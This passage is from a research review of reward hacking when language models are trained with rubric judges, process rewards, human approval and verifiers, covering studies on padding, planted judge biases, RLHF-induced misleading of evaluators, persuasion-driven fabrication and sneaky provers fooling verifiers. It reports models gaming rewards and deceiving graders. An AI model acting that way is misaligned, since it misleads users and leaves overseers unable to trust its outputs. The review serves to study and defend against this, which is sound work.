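Rubric judges can produce a milder version of the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy for a long time on medical and scientific questions with no answer key, using a judge's total score on a written rubric as the reward. The results bear on coherence scores only indirectly, because the criteria concern the whole response and not the steps of an argument.

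To measure hacking, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint and asked three stronger models whether the response met them. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of new credits that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern on medical questions. With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on scientific ones, with no upward trend.

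In about a third of the rejected cases, the judge had credited something that the response only implied or omitted. A judge of reasoning makes a similar mistake when it supplies a missing premise. A policy under training can learn to leave out the difficult part and rely on the judge to fill it in.

Training with the better judge still made responses worse in some ways. The researchers asked the three stronger models to compare responses to medical questions from the trained policy and the original. The models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

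The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% depended on the response being accurate or leaving something out. The trained policy wrote responses 2.8 times as long, with more claims overall and more incorrect claims. The researchers note that this is a correlation, since they did not retrain with a different balance of criteria, and they ran each configuration only once.

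These responses contain more errors, but the result is mainly padding. The same models rated the trained policy favorably when they followed the rubric but marked it down for factual errors when they didn't, so the rubric missed the errors even though they were no harder to see. A rubric for reasoning might work better if responses could fail most of its criteria because of what they include. Adding steps makes it easier to satisfy a criterion such as "mentions the returned books" but harder to satisfy one such as "every step follows from the earlier ones".

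### Planting a weakness in the judge

It is hard to study reward hacking with an ordinary judge, because nobody knows all of its biases in advance. In June 2026, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding biases of their own. Their reward was

R = ordinary judge's score + 0.5b

where b is 1 if the response has a chosen feature and 0 if it doesn't. They tried four features: certain words, a certain format, a blessing, and praise of the response itself. A 4-billion-parameter policy trained with each of these on both instruction-following and medical tasks, which made eight settings.

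The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight cases. In the other two, it seldom produced the feature to begin with, so training had little to reinforce. The policy took between 68 and 478 training steps to find the bonus. On the instruction-following tasks, it started exploiting the bonus for certain words at step 116, but didn't exploit the bonus for self-praise until step 478. Early in training, the words had been slightly more common in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones, while self-praise had been less common in successful responses.

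This pattern is worrying for coherence scores. Fluent, orderly reasoning usually accompanies right answers, so if a judge overrates it, a policy may learn to exploit that weakness early in training.

Self-praise is the planted feature closest to persuasion, and rewarding it lowered scores the most. On an instruction-following test, the policy trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 23.7, compared with 33.3 for a policy trained without any bonus and 31.7 for the untrained model. On medical questions, the scores were 36.1, 47.4 and 42.8, respectively. The other hacked policies also scored below those trained without a bonus, although two of the medical ones scored above the untrained model.

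The experiment shows that a policy can find and exploit a preference for self-praise, but the researchers supplied that preference. It doesn't show that the praise convinced the ordinary judge, or how strong the same bias is in judges that developers use.

### Changing the rubric during training

If the rubric is fixed, a trick that satisfies "well organised" on one problem will also satisfy it on later problems. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried to prevent this by leaving out a random selection of the criteria at each training step. All the rollouts for a problem are still scored on the same criteria, because GRPO has to compare them.

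They first measured how bad the problem was without dropout. They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and every 20 steps they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same test responses. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. On scientific questions, Claude's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. Late in that run, the responses consisted mostly of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of them reached the length limit. The policy had learned to produce padding that GPT-4o-mini gave credit for and Claude didn't.

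Leaving out about half the criteria slowed the decline. The table gives Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy.

| Training | Medical, peak | Medical, average over steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% of criteria left out | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% of criteria left out | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

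The peaks are nearly the same, so dropout mostly helps when a run goes on too long. A developer who used the full rubric and stopped at the peak would have done better than the late average of any dropout run. But finding the peak would require occasional scores from a second judge. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, based on how much the policy's responses would change if it could see the rubric. In their runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the stronger judges' scores.

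Random dropout works less well when several criteria reward nearly the same thing. If three criteria all reward clear organisation and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried Block Dropout, which groups similar criteria and leaves out whole groups at once. It raised Claude's scores further at every model size. A method that instead gave extra weight to the criteria on which rollouts differed most scored 27.0% on medical questions, below the 28.2% for the full rubric with no remedy. These comparisons use one run per setting.

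When a rubric scores both correctness and coherence, the developer should keep the correctness criterion at every step and apply dropout only to the other criteria. If dropout removed the correctness criterion, the whole group would train only on process scores for that step, as it does when every answer is wrong.

### An exact process score

None of these results show whether the trouble comes from rewarding the process at all or from scoring it badly. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with a task where a program can score the reasons exactly. A set of access rules allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved. The trained model explains a decision by citing features. Since there are only 124,416 possible combinations of feature values, the program can work out which features actually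 determined each decision.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the exact score and on several flawed versions of it, for 150 steps each. The exact program also scored every response in the background.

| Reward used in training | Final score under that reward | Final exact score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Whether the cited features are enough to fix the decision | 0.940 | 0.667 |
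| Share of the necessary features cited | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Whether the decision is right | 1.000 | 0.714 |

The exact score before training was 0.731, so rewarding the reasons improved them when the score was accurate. The model learned almost nothing from the decision-only reward because it already stated the right decision nearly every time. In 137 of the 150 steps, all the rollouts in each group earned the same reward.

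The second and third rewards made the explanations worse. Neither penalizes citing irrelevant features, so the model cited more of them. In one case it listed eight features when three determined the decision. The decisions were still right, so these explanations are closer to padding than to convincing errors. But they show that a policy can learn to give worse reasons while its reward approaches the maximum.

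A reward that used a language model as judge did no harm, but the judge only had to identify which features a response cited, and the program did the rest. That is much easier than deciding whether a step follows, so the result is weak evidence about coherence judges. Mang and colleagues' experiment on miracle steps is better evidence that an imperfect judge can help.

Arunkumar and colleagues also tested each reward before training, by giving it pairs of explanations and counting how often it preferred the worse one. The decision-only reward did so 50.4% of the time, no better than chance, compared with 20.8% for the reward that measured whether the features were enough and 13.2% for the one that counted necessary features. At the same rate of wrong preferences, rewards that gave too much credit did more damage than those that gave too little. The damage varied a lot when they repeated the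 experiment with other models and settings, so the test is better at showing which rewards are dangerous than at predicting how much harm they will do.

A developer could run the same test on a coherence judge in an afternoon. For mathematics written in ordinary prose, experts rather than the program would have to rank the pairs, which should include padded solutions, empty ones, and solutions that reason well from a false premise.

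## Whether people are misled, and training for checkable reasoning

Language-model judges can accept a wrong answer because its reasoning reads well. Reasoning also sways people, even when nobody has trained the model to persuade them. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), people were told that an AI lacked an important piece of information that they had. They agreed with it 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with long reasoning. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) also reports that people judged more of a model's answers correct when they saw its reasoning or an explanation written afterwards, though with only 25 people in each group.

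The first of these effects is small, but a policy trained on human approval might produce a larger one, because it can learn which kinds of reasoning people accept.

### Training on human approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model to predict people's ratings, then trains a policy to get high scores from it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training makes a policy's errors harder for people to detect. They chose two tasks with known answers so they could compare what people believed with the truth.

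In the reading task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage but had only three minutes to decide. One reward model was trained on human judgments from this task, and a more general one on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies.

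In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run their own tests. The researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded the policy for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. They chose this reward because the students tended to check programs with a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after | Evaluators' error rate |
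|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% to 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% to 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% to 45.7% |

The paper's abstract gives the increases in false acceptance as 24.1% and 18.3%, but they are percentage points. The acceptance rates cover only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the increases. Correctness barely changed. For the general reward model, *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that correctness fell by 1.8 while approval rose by 9.4.

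Coherence seems to have been part of the problem. Before training, the model's arguments often started out supporting one answer and then drifted towards the other, which alerted the evaluators. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, with more convincing invented evidence and subtler mistakes about cause and effect. The programs, by contrast, became denser and harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests. One wrong program passed all four of a student's tests but only 26.8% of the full set.

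Wen and colleagues also trained policies directly on correctness and had people judge 160 of the 250 questions again. Correctness improved, and false acceptance rose much less than it had under the other rewards. On the reading task, evaluators often chose "unsure" because the explanations, which the reward did not score, weren't very convincing.

### A reward model that never saw the story

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll set out to build on this work and found serious problems in its code, which they describe in the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). In the reading task, the reward model received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but not the story. The policy received only about the first 482 tokens of the story. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of these shortened passages didn't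 contain enough information to answer the question.

The policy usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When the critics reran the original training, the resulting policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then repaired the version with the general reward model. They gave the story to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the policy give its argument before its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original policy had finished at about 50%. In their view, the original experiment is therefore weak evidence about standard RLHF, where a developer would normally make sure that both models had the information they needed.

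Wen's team replied that limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators can't check everything either. That is reasonable to study, but the evaluators in this experiment could search the passage, and the reward model could not. The critics also object that the paper never mentions this restriction. An appendix table does omit the passage from the reward model's inputs, but few readers would have noticed the problem from it, because the table also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, although the policy saw part of it.

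The critics reran one of the three settings and had no human evaluators, so their results don't show how many wrong answers people would accept from the repaired policy. They also trained Llama 3.1 with the text missing again. Accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, so the run didn't meet their definition of reward hacking. The missing text therefore explains why the policy learned so little, but contrary to what their summary suggests, it can't fully explain the hacking in the original setup.

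Flat accuracy also doesn't show that the policy was harmless. A policy's accuracy can stay at 50% while its answers become more convincing, which is roughly what Wen's team reported. Only another human study could show whether that happened here.

This criticism applies less to the programming result, because passing two tests is some evidence that a program works. But the training code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged the dense style that made the programs hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the training without these limits, so it is unclear how much of the 18.3-point increase would remain.

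False acceptance rose much less in the control trained on correctness, although it presumably used the same shortened passages. The most likely reason is that only the control's reward could distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A grader that can't check correctness can only reward plausibility. This also applies to a coherence judge that sees only the steps of Response C. It can verify that 10 + 4 = 14, but without the question it can't verify that 30 books were left on the shelf.

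### Rewarding a change of mind

Some training rewards persuasion openly. In October 2026, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to persuade another language model, playing a juror, to convict. The reward was

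R = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1f

where μ₀ is the juror's initial belief in a conviction, μ₃ is its belief after the third turn, and f is a score for correct formatting. Moving the juror from 0.1 to 0.9 earns 0.8, whether the prosecutor uses the evidence on the list or invents some.

After 100 steps of GRPO, the smaller model's average effect on a sceptical juror rose from 0.49 to 0.86. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six, although the prosecutor was prompted to be honest. The models also fabricated more in two settings outside their training, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

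Not all of these fabrications were deliberate. When the researchers asked the models whether particular claims were true, later versions were worse at recognising fabrications. Teaching them to recognise fabrications raised their accuracy to nearly 100% but barely changed the number of manipulative strategies per trial. Prompts that listed the forbidden strategies helped at first, and so did honest examples, but much of the benefit disappeared during training.

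A penalty in the reward worked better. It subtracted 0.3 for each kind of forbidden strategy in a trial, and after 200 steps it had cut the number of these strategies by more than half. The models also became less persuasive than they did when trained without it. The penalty reduced coercion more than distortion, perhaps partly because six false claims lowered the reward by the same 0.3 as one, so a prosecutor that had already made one false claim lost nothing more by adding others.

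Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their juror, a model, may not behave like a person. The same model also audited the prosecutors' strategies, so it may have missed some of the tricks that worked on it. Research with people supports part of the result. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 76,977 people and found that further training could make a model up to 51% more persuasive (*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, 2025).

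The methods that made these models more persuasive also made them less accurate. But AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that this doesn't mean false claims persuade people better than true ones. A model that includes more facts may run out of reliable ones, so persuasion training can lead to more errors even if nobody finds the errors convincing.

### How a prover-verifier game works

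The persuasion reward is given for convincing someone, whether or not the claim is true. In a prover-verifier game, the reward also depends on convincing a grader, but an answer key determines whether a convincing solution gets it, and the grader is repeatedly retrained on solutions written to fool it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, using GPT-4-family models and grade-school mathematics problems.

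The prover is a large model that writes solutions. Its prompt assigns it one of two roles: helpful, in which it should solve the problem correctly, or sneaky, in which it should reach a wrong answer without being noticed. The verifier is a much smaller model, typically with about a thousandth of the prover's training compute, that scores how likely a solution is to be correct. Each round has three stages:

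1. The verifier starts again from its original weights and learns to score right solutions above wrong ones. Its examples come from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.
2. The prover also starts again from its original weights. It trains by reinforcement learning against the new verifier, in both roles.
3. The new solutions, including the sneaky ones that fooled the verifier, join the examples for the next round.

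The prover writes several solutions to a problem in one role. If V is the verifier's score for a solution, and V′ is that score minus the average for the batch, the reward is

- V′ if V′ is above zero and the answer suits the role
- −V′ if V′ is above zero and the answer doesn't suit the role
- −1 if V′ is zero or below

Suppose the verifier gives the four responses to the library problem the scores below, which average zero. The table shows what each response would earn in each role.

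| Response | V′ | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: right and sound | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| B: right by two errors | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| C: wrong but consistent | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| D: wrong and disjointed | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover is rewarded only for A, which is both correct and convincing. B's answer is correct, but the verifier can't follow its reasoning. C's consistency is rewarded only in the sneaky role, and the next round trains the verifier on C, labelled as wrong. If the verifier learns to spot the misreading, the same trick stops working. A helpful prover therefore has to convince a verifier already trained on many convincing mistakes, which connects convincingness to correctness.

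The connection is weaker on problems the helpful prover can't solve. If four wrong solutions have V′ values of 0.4, 0, 0 and −0.4, their rewards are −0.4, −1, −1 and −1. The most convincing wrong solution gets the smallest penalty, unless its lead over the average is greater than 1, in which case it gets the largest. Kirchner and colleagues chose the flat −1 to make convincingness the first priority, and found that it helped training. Retraining the verifier should limit the damage, since the wrong solutions it is trained on include the helpful prover's.

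The researchers also tried a gate, which gives a reward of V when the answer suits the role and a fixed −2 otherwise. In the helpful role, this is close to the gated rule. It should remove the weakness, but it trained less well. The helpful and sneaky solutions soon developed different styles, and the researchers suspect that the verifier learned to recognise the styles instead of the errors. They tuned this version less carefully, so the comparison is weak evidence against gates in general.

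### What happened to accuracy and human checking

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) compared the game with training on the answer alone. The answer-only policy became the most accurate, but its solutions grew longer, often solved the problem in several ways, and eventually became mostly unintelligible. To test how easy the solutions were to check, the researchers gave 75 people 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct, and collected almost 16,000 judgments. People made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones.

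This is a drawback of grading only the answer, but it is different from persuading people of wrong answers. People can misjudge a solution because it is hard to follow, without finding it convincing. The answer-only policies in Wen's reading task were also unconvincing rather than misleading.

The game did better on this point. By the last round, people judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as those of the original model, although the prover now solved many more problems. But the game improved accuracy only about half as much as answer-only training did, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call the "legibility tax".

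The sneaky prover also improved. In one of OpenAI's examples, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. After one round, the sneaky prover correctly found that Shawna was 9, but then wrote that 5 × 9 = 36. After three rounds, it wrote that Shawna was 3 × 5 = 15 and that her father was 5 × 15 = 75, a solution with the same structure as Response C. GPT-4's ratings of the sneaky solutions showed a similar trend, with the average part of a solution becoming sounder while the worst part remained poor.

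People also found sneaky solutions from later rounds harder to judge, but this result comes from a flawed pilot study. Ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so they may have become tired. If the effect is real, the game trains a model to make convincing errors as a by-product. The helpful and sneaky provers share weights and differ only in their prompts, so a developer would need to be sure that the sneaky behaviour never appeared in ordinary use.

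The verifier's size also mattered. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute was too weak, and training became unstable. One as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool over the rounds, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes. Between those sizes, larger verifiers were harder to fool. With a verifier at a hundredth of the prover's compute, none of the sneaky prover's attacks succeeded within 8,000 steps after the first round.

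A more recent test suggests that a smaller model can often resist a stronger one without this training. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the right answers to 198 difficult science questions but argued for wrong ones for up to 12 rounds. The smaller Haiku 4.5 accepted 12 of the wrong answers, or 18 when Sonnet was also told that its opponent was smaller and instructed to keep up a convincing defence. But Sonnet was only prompted to argue this way, and a prover trained against Haiku for thousands of steps might find weaknesses that prompting would not reveal.

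### Separating the solver from the explainer

A single prover has to both find the right answer and explain it so that a weaker model can check it. Kirchner and colleagues suggested giving these jobs to two models, and Kim and Lee (2026) did this in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They describe the original game as reaching about 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for answer-only training.

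In their version, a solver first trains on correctness alone and then stays fixed. Translators rewrite its solutions for a small verifier. A faithful translator has to keep the solver's answer, while a sneaky translator, which is also given the answer key, has to argue for a wrong one. The verifier and translators then train in rounds, as in the original game.

| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
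|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained on correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver and faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy, as the design should guarantee. The 22.3% figure is a less reliable measure of how much accuracy the ordinary game loses, because the loss is much larger than in the original experiment. Kim and Lee suggest that their prover may have done badly partly because it had no chance to reason before writing its proof.

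When the solver is wrong, as it is on about 43% of the test problems, a faithful translator has to explain a wrong answer. During training, Kim and Lee therefore reverse the sign of the reward when the solver is wrong, so a translation that scores above average gets −v′, where v′ is the verifier's normalised score. A translation that scores at or below average gets −2. Each batch has four translations, so v′ can't exceed about 1.73, and the more convincing translations of a wrong answer always get a higher reward than the unconvincing ones. For example, if the four normalised scores are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, the rewards are −1.34, −0.45, −2 and −2. Training therefore still favours fairly convincing explanations of wrong answers.

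Kim and Lee didn't test the translations on people, so it is also unclear whether people find them easier to check. They say that the translations became shorter and better structured, but their example suggests that shortening may remove steps a reader needs. Readers borrow 42 books from a library one day and three times as many the next, and the question asks for the total. The solver calculates 3 × 42 = 126 and then 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translator calculates 126 and then gives the answer as 168, leaving out the addition. The sneaky translator writes nearly the same solution but gives the answer as 126. A person who checked only whether the answer followed from the last line of working would prefer the sneaky version.

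## Proofs and other work with no answer key

A prover-verifier game needs an answer key to decide which convincing solutions to reward. Most proof problems have no key. They state a claim and ask for an argument, so a good solution and a bad one can end on the same line. With no final answer to check, a judge has to supply c as well as q in the gated rule, R = c(0.6 + 0.4q).

Response B reaches the right number of books because its two errors cancel, but a proof with an invalid step hasn't established its claim, even if the claim is true. A failed proof may lack only a single line, or it may rest on an idea that could never work. A policy may write many proofs that almost work before it completes one, so a developer has to decide how much credit to give a nearly complete proof.

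### Training a verifier to find faults

DeepSeek gave up on process reward models for R1, but later trained a model that both writes and grades proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses three grades. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors or missing details gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap gets 0. A proof that relies on a result from a published paper can't get 1 unless it proves that result too.

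To train the verifier, the researchers collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to grade a sample. The verifier sees the problem and the proof but no reference solution. It lists the faults it finds and predicts a grade s′. If s is the mathematicians' grade, a correctly formatted reply earns

1 − |s′ − s|

This reward has a loophole because it doesn't depend on whether the verifier's objections are true. Suppose a proof divides by a quantity that might be zero, and the mathematicians score it 0.5. The verifier could miss that fault, object to a valid inequality instead, predict 0.5 and still earn the full reward.

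Shao and colleagues close the loophole with meta-verification, in which a second model checks whether the faults the verifier reports exist and whether they justify its grade. They trained this model on analyses graded by mathematicians, then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, m. In the example, an m of 0 for the false objection would cut the reward from 1 to 0.

The average quality score of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted grades stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier assigned those scores, and the verifier had been trained to earn high scores from it, so some of the rise may not reflect better analysis. There is still a good argument for the method, because checking a fault that someone has pointed out is easier than finding one.

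### Rewarding a proof writer for admitting faults

When the researchers asked a proof writer to grade its own work in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find a flaw. They therefore made honest self-assessment part of the reward:

R = 0.76s + 0.24m(1 − |s′ − s|)

Here s is the verifier's grade for the proof, s′ is the writer's own grade, and m is the meta-verification score for the writer's self-analysis. A response in the wrong format receives no reward. The table gives the rewards when m is 1.

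| Verifier's grade | Writer claims 1 | Writer claims 0.5 | Writer claims 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

A proof with a higher grade always earns more than one with a lower grade, whatever the writer says about it. Within a grade, the accurate claim earns the most. This matters when every proof in a group fails, which is where the additive rule is most dangerous. If one of four failed proofs admits its fatal error and the others claim success, the rewards are 0.24, 0, 0 and 0, and GRPO gives the honest response an advantage of +1.73. Training then reinforces candour instead of polish. (It reinforces the failed proof along with the admission.)

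But the formula rewards agreement with the verifier, so it favors honesty only when the verifier is right. Suppose the verifier misses a flaw and gives the proof a 1. A writer that admits the flaw and gives its own proof a 0 earns 0.76, while one that doesn't mention the flaw earns 1.00.

The verifier therefore has to improve as the writer does. To get new training labels, Shao and colleagues run the verifier many times on each new proof and have the meta-verifier check every analysis that reports a fault. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses that gave the lowest grade, the proof gets that grade. If it confirms no reported fault, the proof gets 1. They discard unclear cases or send them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced all human labels. They report that its labels agreed well with expert judgment but give no figures. If every analysis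 missed a flaw, the next verifier would be trained to accept it.

For the hardest contests, the model started with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each, then revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians, not the verifier, marked the final proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human score was 90. On problems it couldn't fully solve, it usually identified the real faults in its proof. Shao and colleagues didn't train a version without the self-assessment term, so it is unclear how much that term contributed.

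Other models have since done better at the Olympiad. In July 2026, *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reported a perfect score at that year's IMO. Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each earned 35 of the 42 points a year earlier. The best model got six or seven of the ten research-level problems in First Proof right, according to *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026).

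### Marks out of seven

Olympiad examiners use a finer scale, from 0 to 7, with a marking scheme for each problem. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had a language model write such schemes, and experts judged about 85% of them reasonable. One problem asks for a proof that a certain polynomial has a root that isn't a real number. Its scheme gives

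- 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case
- 2 points for showing that two related polynomials have a zero coefficient in the same position
- 2 points for deducing that a third polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row
- 2 points for proving that such a polynomial can't have only distinct real roots.

The scheme also caps a proof with a flawed final part at 5 points and one that stops after the second part at 3. Merely stating theorems or checking examples earns nothing. If a proof completes the first three parts and gets 1 point for a partial, flawed attempt at the last, the points add up to 6 and the cap reduces them to 5. The scheme resembles the additive rule with a partial gate, since good work earns credit but a serious gap limits the total.

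Researchers disagree about whether these schemes help a language model judge proofs. Ma and colleagues compared six judges' marks with experts' marks on 435 model-written proofs. OpenAI's o3 differed from the experts by 1.68 points on average when it saw only the problem and the proof, and by 0.96 when it also had the scheme and a reference solution. Much of this gain came from stricter marking. o3 had been giving 0.92 points too many on average, and the added material almost eliminated that bias but only slightly improved its ranking of the proofs. Some weaker judges improved much more at ranking.

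Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, tested whether a judge can tell a correct proof from an incorrect one. They found no significant gain from giving the judge a grading scheme or reference solution. One Qwen judge's F1 score rose only from 37.2 to 39.3. When two judges had to pick the best of several proofs, the extra material helped neither and made one worse.

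The two results are compatible. With a scheme, a judge doesn't have to guess how many points each part is worth, but it still has to notice invalid steps, which is harder. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested this by planting subtle errors in official solutions to six Olympiad problems. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, two experts' marks agreed at 0.76. Without a scheme and reference solution, no model's agreement with the experts exceeded 0.53, and supplying both raised agreement by only 0.06 on average. Even with both, Gemini 3 Pro gave about 1.4 points too many. The flawed proofs closely followed the reference solution, which may have made them look better than they were.

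Mahdavi and colleagues also found signs that judges respond to style. They trained a judge with reinforcement learning on human verdicts, and the share of its accepted proofs that were correct rose from 22.9% to 54.0%. They then tested it on problems with numerical answers, using equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. The share of accepted solutions that were right barely changed, from 60.4% to 62.6%, while the share of right solutions that the judge accepted fell from 67% to 17%. The judge had become much stricter but not much better at spotting wrong mathematics. They suspect that it had learned to detect things like missing justifications.

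On one set of human-graded proofs, a simple rule that ignored the reasoning was right 65.1% of the time, compared with 61.4% for GPT-4.1. The rule rejected every solution to a problem containing the word "triangle" and accepted any other solution containing a row of three dashes. It worked because the models that wrote the proofs were bad at geometry, and the better models happened to separate sections with dashes. A policy trained on the rule's scores could learn to add dashes in one update.

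*QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) used marks out of seven as a training reward for a model with 4 billion parameters. The model first learned to imitate 7,500 proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, including incorrect ones, and was then trained with GRPO. GRPO raised its score from 33.3% to 44.9% on one proof benchmark but only from 39.5% to 40.0% on another. With about two million tokens of reasoning per problem, it scored 62.6% and 56.9% on the two benchmarks, roughly level with DeepSeekMath-V2, which is about 170 times larger.

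An experienced evaluator read a sample of the proofs and found no clear evidence of reward hacking, although the automatic grader was sometimes too generous and gave one flawed proof far too high a mark. This is encouraging for partial credit. But Qu and colleagues had removed the problems that the original model never solved, and with 16 rollouts per problem, only 2–3% of groups contained no successful proof. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about groups whose best-marked proof is still wrong.

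### Eight checks that must agree

A developer who worries more about accepting bad proofs than rejecting good ones can have each proof checked several times and require it to pass every check. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. Its trained verifier reads each proof eight times, and the proof passes only if the verifier accepts it every time. GPT-5.5, the best model tested, passed on 64.5% of the undergraduate problems and 48.9% of the doctoral ones.

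The cost in good proofs is smaller than it sounds. Kong and colleagues tested the rule on 94 proofs with expert verdicts.

| | One reading | All eight must accept |
|---|---|---|
| Good proofs accepted | 81.4% | 79.4% |
| Bad proofs rejected | 77.0% | 85.0% |

If the eight readings made independent mistakes, only 0.814⁸, or 19%, of good proofs would pass. The actual figure is 79.4%, so the readings mostly repeat one another. This keeps the rule from rejecting many good proofs, but it also limits how many bad ones it can catch. One reading accepts 23% of bad proofs and all eight accept 15%, so about two-thirds of the bad proofs that one reading accepts are accepted by all eight. DeepSeek's 64 analyses also come from a single model, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than agreement among 64 independent analyses.

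The errors also affect the benchmark scores. If the verifier's error rates on the whole benchmark were the same as on the 94 proofs, GPT-5.5's true success rates would be about 77% and 53%. That correction is probably too large, because the 94 proofs came from a collection chosen for being hard to judge.

Kong and colleagues had experts read each proof to the end instead of stopping at the first error. The experts separated fatal errors, which break the argument, from recoverable ones, such as a slip in notation. This distinction is a sensible way to define "nearly complete", but judges often get it wrong. As a judge, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 good proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, often about a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation.

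They also found that judges often reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of bad proofs, but only 55.1% when it also had to explain the fault correctly. This supports DeepSeek's worry about invented faults. Training may reduce the problem. A verifier rewarded only for its verdict correctly rejected 67.3% of the bad proofs among the 94, and one also rewarded for its reasons rejected 72.1%. The difference is only a few proofs, but here experts supplied the labels, so the verifier wasn't grading itself.

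### Steps that a machine can check

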